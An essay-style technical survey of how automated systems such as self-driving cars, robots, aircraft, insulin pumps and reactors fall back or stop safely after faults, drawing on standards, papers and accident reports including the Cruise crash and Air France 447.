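Stored stops apply a more general idea that Lui Sha set out in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex design backs up a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system approaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller was based on the control laws of the older 747.

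Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on running systems, and more recently to keep neural networks within safe limits, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires the simple controller only to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it does not have to do everything the complex one does. For example, a few lines of code can brake a vehicle at a busy junction, though finding a way through may require a neural network.

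The monitor must switch to the simple controller while a safe stop is still possible. If that controller can only brake, the last acceptable moment is when the stopping distance equals the clear distance. Switching earlier leaves a margin for error but causes more unnecessary halts, which some later versions try to reduce by letting the two controllers exchange information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation to perception. Without it, a proven braking controller is of little help against perception faults, because a monitor that relies on the same faulty object list as the complex controller will not detect the danger or switch.

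### What the caution costs

Checking planned paths can prevent collisions without stopping the car very often. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on 1,118 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. Two planners each propose a path, and a shared check rejects a path if it predicts that the car would cause a collision within two seconds. If both paths are rejected, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

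The car caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable from the start. The car used the emergency stop in only 0.12% of time steps, partly because one planner often had an acceptable path when the other did not. The overall driving score, which includes progress, also rose. However, the check assumes that other road users keep their present speed and direction, so it cannot guarantee safety if a driver suddenly turns or a pedestrian steps into view.

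Planning for hidden pedestrians takes more time. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a crossing where people stepped out from behind a parked truck. They ran each controller 50 times. The results below are for a car that starts 180 m away at 2 m/s.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes whenever it estimates any risk | 100% | 55.5 s |
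| Always stops at the crossing | 96% | 34.6 s |
| Tracks a set speed | 100% | 32.7 s |
| Limits the estimated risk to 10% | 98% | 26.9 s |

The most cautious controller took twice as long as the risk-limiting one and avoided one more collision in 50 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The set-speed controller seems just as safe here, but it avoided a collision in only 74% of runs when the car started closer and faster. The test was much harsher than an ordinary street, with pedestrians appearing every few seconds. No regulator would accept a 10% risk of a collision at each crossing.

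A planner can also avoid collisions without reaching its goal. In *DualShield* (2026), one planner had no collisions but never reached its target lane, while the best planner had no collisions and succeeded every time. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) tested a planner that reached its goal in only 58% of its collision-free runs. In the rest, it repeatedly failed to find a permissible path and froze. Collision rates alone don't show these failures, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends also publishing how often a system uses its fallbacks.

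### Hardware for finishing the trip, or only for stopping

When a car loses a sensor, it may be able to finish its trip at a lower speed. If its remaining sensors can confirm 20 m of clear road, it can drive at up to 43 km/h and still stop in time, which is fast enough for most city streets but dangerously slow on a motorway. A car that only has to stop after a failure needs less equipment, so designers have to decide whether the car should stop or continue when they select the hardware.

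Ferreira and Fallahi compare the two policies for their synthetic car, which has eight sensors among its 18 main components. The car must keep at least 70% of its normal perception performance to continue in a degraded mode, but only 50% to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The original design had to keep driving after any sensing fault, and in six cases it failed the test of coverage in each direction. The largest shortfall occurred in fog with the radars not working, when the car could not measure the relative speed of objects ahead well enough. The same hardware passed once the designers allowed the car to stop when cameras, lidars or radars failed.

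The policy also affects which parts designers can leave out. Removing sensors one at a time produced 292 additional failures of directional coverage under the original policy, and 73 when every kind of sensing fault led to a stop. Moving part of the rear lidar's function to the front lidar and removing the rear unit gave the largest saving, 5.55% of lifetime cost.

That figure leaves out interrupted trips, towing and time off the road, which are the main costs of stopping more often. The inputs are also invented, so the study does not show which policy is cheaper for a real fleet. An operator would need to know how often sensors fail and what each stranded car costs, and might choose different hardware for city and motorway use.

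### Assuming limits on what others do

If cars had to plan for everything that other road users could physically do, traffic would come to a standstill. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, cannot prevent the cars on both sides from swerving into it at once. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car could avoid all such situations only by never leaving the car park.

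Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, requires the car to be safe as long as other people behave within reasonable limits. It is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though the car may still be involved in one. Its rules include taking care where visibility is limited and avoiding any collision that the car can avoid without causing another.

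For a car following another, let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. During its reaction time *t*, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to *g*. It then brakes at no less than *a*, while the front car brakes at no more than *A*. The minimum safe gap is

*vt* + *gt*²/2 + (*v* + *gt*)²/(2*a*) − *u*²/(2*A*)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, including any acceleration before it reacts. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking.

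Suppose both cars are doing 90 km/h, *t* is 0.5 seconds, *g* is 2 m/s², *a* is 5 m/s² and *A* is 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 41 m. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, *A* would be infinite and the gap would be 80 m. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into an 80 m gap, and the rear car would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these limits, because a larger *A* is a safer assumption but makes the car drive more timidly.

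### When the assumptions are false

If the front car in this example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the proof no longer applies, and the rear car could hit it at up to 32 km/h. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that better tyres or brakes can let a car brake harder than an assumed limit. The rear car's braking is uncertain too, because it depends on wear, temperature, slope and the road surface. If ice reduces *a* to 2 m/s², the required gap grows from 41 m to 143 m. The car would be almost unusable if it always assumed ice, but if it assumed a dry road, the guarantee would not hold on icy winter roads.

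Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself can give too small a gap. It compares where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide before then if the rear one has better brakes. Suppose a car that can brake at 10 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s². At 90 km/h, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero. The corrected formula gives about 2 m, because the car is still closing in while it reacts and starts to brake.

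To deal with changing conditions, they suggest dividing the operational design domain into small sets, such as dry and level or icy and steep, each with its own proven limits. The proof within each set stays exact, but the car may still be uncertain which set applies. When it is unsure, it can choose a more cautious one.

Perception errors undermine the guarantee more directly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot ensure a safe gap to a vehicle that the car has not detected. Designers who assume a limit also, in effect, treat anything beyond it as impossible. If they assume that pedestrians walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, the calculation does not account for the running child behind the van.

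The car therefore needs a response for when the stop it planned earlier no longer fits the situation. As a last resort, *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) follows the fail-safe path anyway, without checking it again. *AutoAgent0* (2026) similarly brakes when it has no acceptable path, though without the assurance that a verified path gives. Braking is still usually the right choice, as it would have been in Tempe.

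Stopping can be the wrong choice when the danger is behind the vehicle. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision if other road users do not behave as assumed. A driver who follows 10 m behind at 90 km/h and takes a second to react travels 25 m before braking, so will probably hit a car that stops hard. Under RSS, that driver would be responsible, but the collision still adds to the harm of stopping.

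## Carrying out the stop, and systems that cannot safely stop

Even a gentle stop can cause a collision several minutes later if the car comes to rest in a bad place. Designers therefore have to choose when the car should stop, how quickly it slows down, and where it comes to rest.

### The minimal risk condition

Most of the industry takes its terms from SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The definition sets no limit on the remaining risk, so even a stop in a fast lane can meet it.

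Some definitions have become more modest. In January 2020, the British standards body BSI described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later it changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk, and BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) keeps that idea. A 2026 proposal for a UN technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

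### Four ways to end a trip

| Manoeuvre | What the car has to sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Braking straight ahead | Almost nothing | The road bends, or the driver behind is too close |
| Stopping in lane | The lane's edges and the vehicle ahead | The car becomes an obstacle in moving traffic |
| Pulling over | Also the space beside the car and the traffic approaching from behind | Somebody is already in that space, or arrives there first |
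| Driving on to a refuge, such as a lay-by or a car park | Nearly everything that normal driving needs, for longer | Another sensor fails, or the car misses a hazard on the way |

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk" even if it might end in a good place, since any other manoeuvre might too. Several of them earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe.

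Stops further down the table are usually in better places, but reaching those places takes more sensing. A car often has to end its trip when it has just lost some of its sensing. For example, a broken rear lidar is a strong reason for a car to leave the motorway, but it also makes it hard for the car to check that the next lane is clear.

A rough calculation shows when moving over is still worthwhile. Let *m* be the probability of a collision while the car moves over, *a* the probability per minute that something hits it in its lane, *b* the same probability on the shoulder, and *T* the number of minutes until help arrives. If all these collisions would be equally harmful and the probabilities are small, the car should move over when

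*m* < (*a* − *b*)*T*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 in 1,000 on a motorway, *b* is 1 in 50,000 and help takes 30 minutes. The right-hand side is then 2.9%, so the car should move over even if its damaged sensors give the move a 2% chance of ending in a collision. On a quiet street, *a* might be only 1 in 100,000. The right-hand side would then be 0.03% even if the kerb were perfectly safe, so with the same 2% risk the car should stay in its lane.

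BSI's two examples fit this pattern. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road may steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar may halt immediately.

### Planning the stop before the sensors fail

Planners with a stored stop avoid the paradox by planning the stop while the sensors still work. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes an extreme case of this approach, a prototype that can stop a car after all its electronics have failed, for example in a lightning strike.

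While the car drives normally, a planning unit calculates at least every quarter of a second how hard the car should brake if everything failed before the next calculation, and sets a valve to match. If the electronics fail, their watchdog signal stops, and stored hydraulic pressure flows through the valve to the brakes. A light lock holds the steering wheel at its current angle so that the car follows a predictable curve, but a person in the driver's seat can still overcome it.

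The valve would usually be set for full braking on a dry city street, but it would be set for gentler braking on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind. In one simulated example, a car is about to join a highway at roughly 60 km/h with a vehicle close behind it. Full braking risks a rear-end collision, but gentler braking along the curve of the slip road stops the car before it enters the highway. The planner can also penalise stopping in places such as railway crossings, even when it detects no train.

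The stop depends entirely on a prediction made before the failure. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 60 km/h takes more than five seconds to stop, and during that time it cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps out. The prototype also needs working brakes and hydraulics. Beyerer and colleagues present the prototype as a baseline for failures that no other safety system covers.

### The limits in UN Regulation 157

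*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver remains available to take over. The system may drive at up to 130 km/h, and only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

When the system cannot continue, it issues a takeover request to the driver. If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. The car should normally aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. A car that holds 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds covers 361 metres, then another 163 metres while braking at that rate. Fail-passive equipment that switched itself off would therefore not be enough, because the system has to keep the car in its lane for about half a kilometre after detecting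 that it cannot continue.

The system must stop where doing so reduces the risk most under the circumstances. A system that can only stop in its own lane is limited to 60 km/h. To go faster, it must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The permitted speed therefore depends on how safely the system can stop, much as it depends on the clear distance ahead for the planners in the previous section.

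The lane-change rules also put numbers on the sensing paradox. If the car detects nobody approaching in the next lane, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond its rearward sensing range. That vehicle may be doing 30 km/h more than the speed limit, up to 160 km/h. Moving over must not force its driver to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². Let *w* be the assumed speed of that vehicle and *u* the car's own speed, both in metres per second. For a move into a slower lane, with the 0.4-second delay that the rules allow when the approaching vehicle has been in view for a second, the car needs a rearward range of

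0.4(*w* − *u*) + (*w* − *u*)²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5*u*

The first term is the distance the other vehicle closes before it brakes, the second is the distance it closes while braking, and the third is a half-second gap. The results for a road with a limit of 130 km/h are as follows.

| Car's speed when it starts to change lanes | Rearward range needed |
|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 31 m |
| 100 km/h | 58 m |
| 60 km/h | 124 m |
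| 30 km/h | 195 m |

Slowing down is usually the cautious response to poor sensing, but it makes the lane change harder. A car in the middle lane with a weakened rear sensor may do better to move over before braking. The last move, onto the hard shoulder, requires much less rear sensing range because the rules assume that a vehicle there is doing at most 80 km/h. A car at 60 km/h needs only about 15 metres.

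Under Regulation 157, the system must switch itself off after the stop. The car may not move away without manual input, so a person must decide whether to move off. The driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

A robotaxi has no driver to hand control to. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Unsafe stopping places may go unreported under these rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal on the draft rules' reporting requirements, notes that the draft did not require a report when a car reached its stopped condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

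### What a car can achieve and what it ought to

If a minimal risk condition is just the best stop a car can make, a badly equipped car can meet the definition by stopping anywhere. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, addresses this in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society by splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is what the car can reach given all its present limits, including those of its automated driving system. The *expected* condition is what it should reach given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the driving system.

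If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys sensors that the driving system needs, the car may be unable to tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can do, but it is still expected to stop on the shoulder. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

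The distinction keeps a developer from lowering the standard by leaving out a backup. It also separates SAE level 3, where a human has to be ready to take over, from level 4, where the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop counted as a minimal risk condition, every level 3 car that could brake to a halt without its driver would qualify as level 4. By Smith's reasoning, spray that blinds the cameras would not excuse a stop in the lane if people could still drive through it.

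Smith acknowledges that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed for automation from the start. The expected condition also describes only where the car should end up, not whether a car with damaged sensors should risk moving there.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car with no passengers hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned.

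| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into a crosswalk beyond the junction, against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is still accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses continuous track of her |
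| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop |
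| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h, and its software never detected that someone was trapped. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if the wheel slip had not put the software into a degraded mode.

The first stop was the right action, but it came late. The software was no longer reliably tracking a pedestrian, so it braked for something in the road ahead that might be a person. If it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, it would have avoided hitting her. Even earlier, by 4.8 seconds before the impact, it had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

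The second action was based partly on the collision detector misclassifying the crash as a side impact, after which clearing the lane can be sensible if the impact is minor. The detector made this error partly because the car's own body hid the pedestrian from the lidars at close range, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. Investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the crash is an example of functional insufficiency.

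Halting and pulling over therefore required different evidence. An unidentified object in the road was enough to justify braking, but pulling over required evidence that nobody was under or beside the car. The software had no such evidence. The car had just hit something the software classified as a possible person, and the software had then lost track of it.

The balance of harms had changed too. From 1.78 seconds onwards, the car could stay halted by doing nothing, as when a computer denies access to a file. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a city lane for two more minutes, moving off is justified only when the probability that someone is trapped is below 0.01%. Staying still by default after any collision would have been correct here, even with the misclassification.

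The car might not have had to wait long, because remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened, although they would have needed some time to understand it. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for such staff after a collision, and says the position of every vulnerable person nearby should be unambiguous before it moves. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

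According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to the department the next day. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

European rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, now require more caution in a similar situation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that recognises it has been damaged to go directly to a minimal risk condition, after which a driver can move it manually. The approval tests also check that a parked car will not start when the smallest object the system must detect is close to it, although a test with an object underneath would be closer to the San Francisco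 case.

### Stops that caused harm

Stopping and staying put can also do damage. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects 11 publicly documented entries about automated vehicles that stopped badly or failed to respond properly to people. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. In the same city in 2024, several cars pulled over because of a storm and partly blocked traffic where they stopped, including on a ramp.

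In both cases the car may have reduced its own risk of a collision while increasing the risk to somebody else. A planner that minimises only the chance of a collision gives no weight to a patient waiting for an ambulance. In the threshold *p* > *S*/*C*, *S* should include this harm, which might range from almost nothing to a death depending on what is happening near the stopped car, as well as the harm that depends on traffic speed.

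The collection can't show how often this happens, because Tandon and colleagues had no count of the stops that went well. The news also seldom covers stops that prevent crashes, but often covers stops that block ambulances. Five of the 11 entries come from one source, coverage of a California hearing, and some describe a recurring complaint rather than a single event. One entry concerns a delivery robot. Others involve cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, and in the Cruise crash, also on the list, the car caused the additional injury when it moved again. The list is more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for deciding whether cars stop too readily.

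### Leaving a stop

A stopped car must eventually be moved. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine how this happens for privately owned cars and find that regulations and standards give few details about it. They list nearly 30 reasons a car might have stopped, and the reason affects what it can do next. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be fit to drive when the rain ends, but a car with a failed power supply will not recover by waiting.

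A remote operator broadly has three choices: leave the stopped car where it is, move it slowly to a better place using the functions that still work, or return it to traffic. There is a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane, but the radio link may drop partway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have been steering around the stationary car may also not expect it to move.

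On a hard shoulder, staying may be the better choice even for a car that has fully recovered. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 14 seconds and 193 metres to reach 100 km/h, and it has to find a gap in traffic already moving at that speed. Kröger and Brettin suggest that an operator may reasonably leave such a car there.

Rules differ on who must approve a vehicle's departure from its minimal risk condition. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 (2024) always requires human interaction. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the car away, only a driver on the spot may do so. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault remains.

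Their analysis is exploratory. They worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, and they ranked the risks in their diagrams by judgement rather than measurement. They do identify a problem that better remote operators could not solve, which is that a car may stop where both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. They argue that designers should probably exclude such a road from the operational design domain. A long bridge without a shoulder might be an example, because the car could drive across it but would have nowhere acceptable to stop.

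### Machine stops, and robots that fall over

Factory engineers have long distinguished between stopping a machine and cutting its power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Power after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then lose power | Off |
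| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control | On |

Which stop is safest depends on the machine and on which parts still work, so the category numbers are not a safety ranking. A heavy spinning roller may coast for a minute after a category 0 stop cuts its power, while a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it in seconds. But unlike a category 0 stop, a category 1 stop needs a working motor and controller. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that keeps its power could start moving again. Where people work near a machine after a category 2 stop, a separate safety function usually monitors the machine and cuts the power if it moves. The Cruise car's first stop resembled a category 2 stop without such a monitor, since the car kept its power and its permission to drive.

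A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. A category 0 stop makes it collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. An object dropped from 1.7 metres hits the floor at about 21 km/h, and a robot of that height can weigh as much as an adult. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing, but it has to keep moving its joints to stay balanced.

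The usual fallback is a form of category 1 stop, in which the robot kneels, sits or lowers itself to the ground before its motors lose power. Boston Dynamics' control software for its four-legged robot Spot offers both a stop that cuts motor power immediately and one that lets the robot settle first. The sensing paradox also applies here, because kneeling requires working joints and a reliable sense of balance, and the failure of either may be the reason for the stop. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping people farther away than the robot could fall, or by supporting the robot from above during tests.

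Standards have only begun to cover systems that cannot safely stop. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, deals mostly with arms on a stable base. That same year, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

### Aircraft and drones

An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so its fallback must be another way of flying. During an automatic landing in fog, the right fallback can change within seconds. A *fail-passive* landing system disconnects after a fault without disturbing the aircraft's balance or path, and the pilot must then take over. Airlines therefore use such systems with a decision height, often 50 feet (15 metres), at which the pilot must climb away unless they can see enough of the runway to land. At a typical rate of descent, an aircraft at 50 feet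 is about four seconds from the ground.

A fail-operational landing system has enough duplicate equipment to complete an automatic landing after a single fault. If part of that equipment fails above the alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet, the crew normally abandons the approach, or continues only if the visibility is good enough for a less capable system. If the failure happens below the alert height, the remaining equipment lands the aircraft. The default changes to continuing because climbing away from close to the ground has its own risks and a second fault in the last few seconds is very unlikely.

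In cruise, the fallback is usually to divert to another airport. Regulators limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from a suitable airport, measured in flying time on one engine. Many are approved for 180 minutes. The aircraft must remain fail-degraded for that long, so its manufacturer and airline have to show that a second engine failure in that time is extremely unlikely. Some smaller aircraft also have a fallback for when the pilot stops responding. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engine.

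A small drone that loses its radio link can usually hover, land where it is, or climb to a preset height and fly back to its starting point. Returning often gives the best landing place, but the drone needs to know its position, and the preset height has to clear every obstacle on the way. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Landing in place requires little more than a height estimate, but the drone may come down on a road or in a crowd. If the drone also loses satellite positioning, it may have no better option than to descend. Cutting the motors is a last resort, for example when the drone is about to leave its permitted area, and some drones carry a parachute to slow the fall.

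Larger drones that lose their control link follow a stored route to a holding area and then to a landing site, so air traffic controllers can predict where they will go. This stored response can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control and landed it. The Navy said a software fault had kept the drone from following its lost-link instructions.

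### Insulin pumps without a glucose reading

An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose every few minutes using a glucose sensor under the skin. If the readings stop, continuing to adjust the dose would be guesswork, and too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. But people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin even when they don't eat, and because a pump supplies only the fast-acting kind, their blood can become dangerously acidic within hours if the pump stops.

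The fallback is a modest background dose of insulin that does not depend on the missing glucose readings. After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 5 pump delivers the lower of two background rates, the one in the user's settings or the one it has learned. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G delivers a conservative fixed rate for up to four hours before it leaves its automatic mode. Both pumps alert the user, who can measure glucose with a finger prick.

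This is a continuing default with less authority. The pump keeps supplying insulin but makes no automatic corrections for high glucose. The lower rate errs towards high glucose because that usually takes hours to become an emergency, whereas an insulin overdose can become one much sooner. This still depends on the person responding to an alert, which is less certain at night.

Many pumps do halt insulin for a limited time when readings show that glucose is falling towards a dangerous level. Unlike when readings are missing, the pump then has evidence for the halt, and new readings will show when to resume.

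### Reactors that stay hot

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a power cut lets them drop. This is the simplest form of de-energise to trip. But the radioactive products of the reaction go on releasing heat. This decay heat is 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power just after shutdown, between 1 and 1.5% after an hour, and about 0.4% after a day. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces about 12 megawatts one day after shutdown, which is enough to damage the core if nothing carries the heat away.

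When a reactor shuts down, its chain reaction must therefore stop while its cooling continues. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. Diesel generators kept the cooling systems running until about 50 minutes later, when a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the other electrical equipment. All three cores eventually melted.

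At the first reactor, a fail-safe default meant for leaks made matters worse when the power failed. The reactor's isolation condenser could cool the core without pumps, by letting steam condense in a tank of water and flow back under gravity. Its pipes had valves that closed if a sensor circuit detected a leak, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. A Japanese government committee found that when the circuit lost power, it sent the same signal as it would for a broken pipe. Valves closed, and the condenser largely stopped cooling the reactor.

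Some newer reactors avoid this dependence on power. In Westinghouse's AP1000, key cooling valves open when they lose power or air pressure, and water then circulates by gravity and natural convection. The design is meant to cool the core for 72 hours without outside electricity or operator action. After that, someone has to refill the tank that supplies water to cool the outside of the containment vessel.

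## Handing the decision to people, and many vehicles halting at once

Many fallbacks eventually require a person to act. Someone has to refill the AP1000's tank after 72 hours, and someone has to decide whether a car stranded in a motorway lane can move. Driverless vehicles often halt and signal for human help when their software can't resolve a situation, and some AI agents wait for a person to approve an action. This seems to be the most cautious default, since the machine does nothing until somebody with better judgement has looked at the problem.

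Handing the decision to a person assumes that someone is free to answer and can understand the situation in time. An airliner's pilots are always on board, but they may not understand what has gone wrong. A remote assistant may see the answer immediately but have many other cars waiting.

### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. According to the official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably then blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed.

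The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots (510 km/h) to 60 knots (110 km/h). The aircraft's computers detected that their speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

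| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other says they have lost the speeds |
| About 30 s | The left speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds without a break |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
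| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The autopilot's default was to halt by disconnecting. The aircraft could not halt in flight, so two pilots had to take over immediately, without warning and without knowing why.

The original fault lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 on the right. In that control mode the aircraft would have stayed nearly level without any nose-up or nose-down input, and the copilot needed only small corrections to keep the wings level. Instead he pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled.

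BEA found that the crew had little information in the cockpit to help them diagnose the problem. No message showed that the speed readings disagreed. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and one included a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, at times directed the pilot to raise the nose.

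The stall warning also misled them later. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. The check had failed open, because missing data silenced the warning just as a safe angle would. When the copilot eventually lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

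Other crews had also failed to make the expected diagnosis before these two pilots did. BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those crews appears to have applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. They kept control, so a sudden handover does not usually end in disaster. In their safety model, regulators rated the loss of airspeed readings "major" because they expected pilots to steady the aircraft and quickly find the right procedure. Boeing gave MCAS the same rating on a similar assumption.

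A different default might have given the crew more time. The aircraft could still measure its pitch and roll, so software could in principle have held both steady, with fixed thrust, for the minute that the speed readings were missing. It would have kept operating with less authority, as the insulin pump does when it delivers only its background dose. Turbulence would have made the aircraft harder to hold steady, and the pilots would still have needed to take over if the probes had stayed blocked.

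### Asking from a standstill

If a car has stopped in an acceptable place, it can wait while the human assistant studies the scene and asks a colleague, though this makes the delay longer.

In remote assistance, a remote worker gives information or advice while the car's own software keeps driving. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes over the radio link, so delays matter much more. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its overseas staff, during which a car doing 40 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

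When the car encounters something it cannot resolve, such as cones across its lane, it slows down or stops and sends a question with its camera views to an available human assistant. The assistant studies the views and might reply that the right lane is closed and the left one is open. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the car then compares the reply with what its own sensors detect. If the two agree and the move is within its safety limits, the car proceeds. Otherwise it sends another question or stays where it is.

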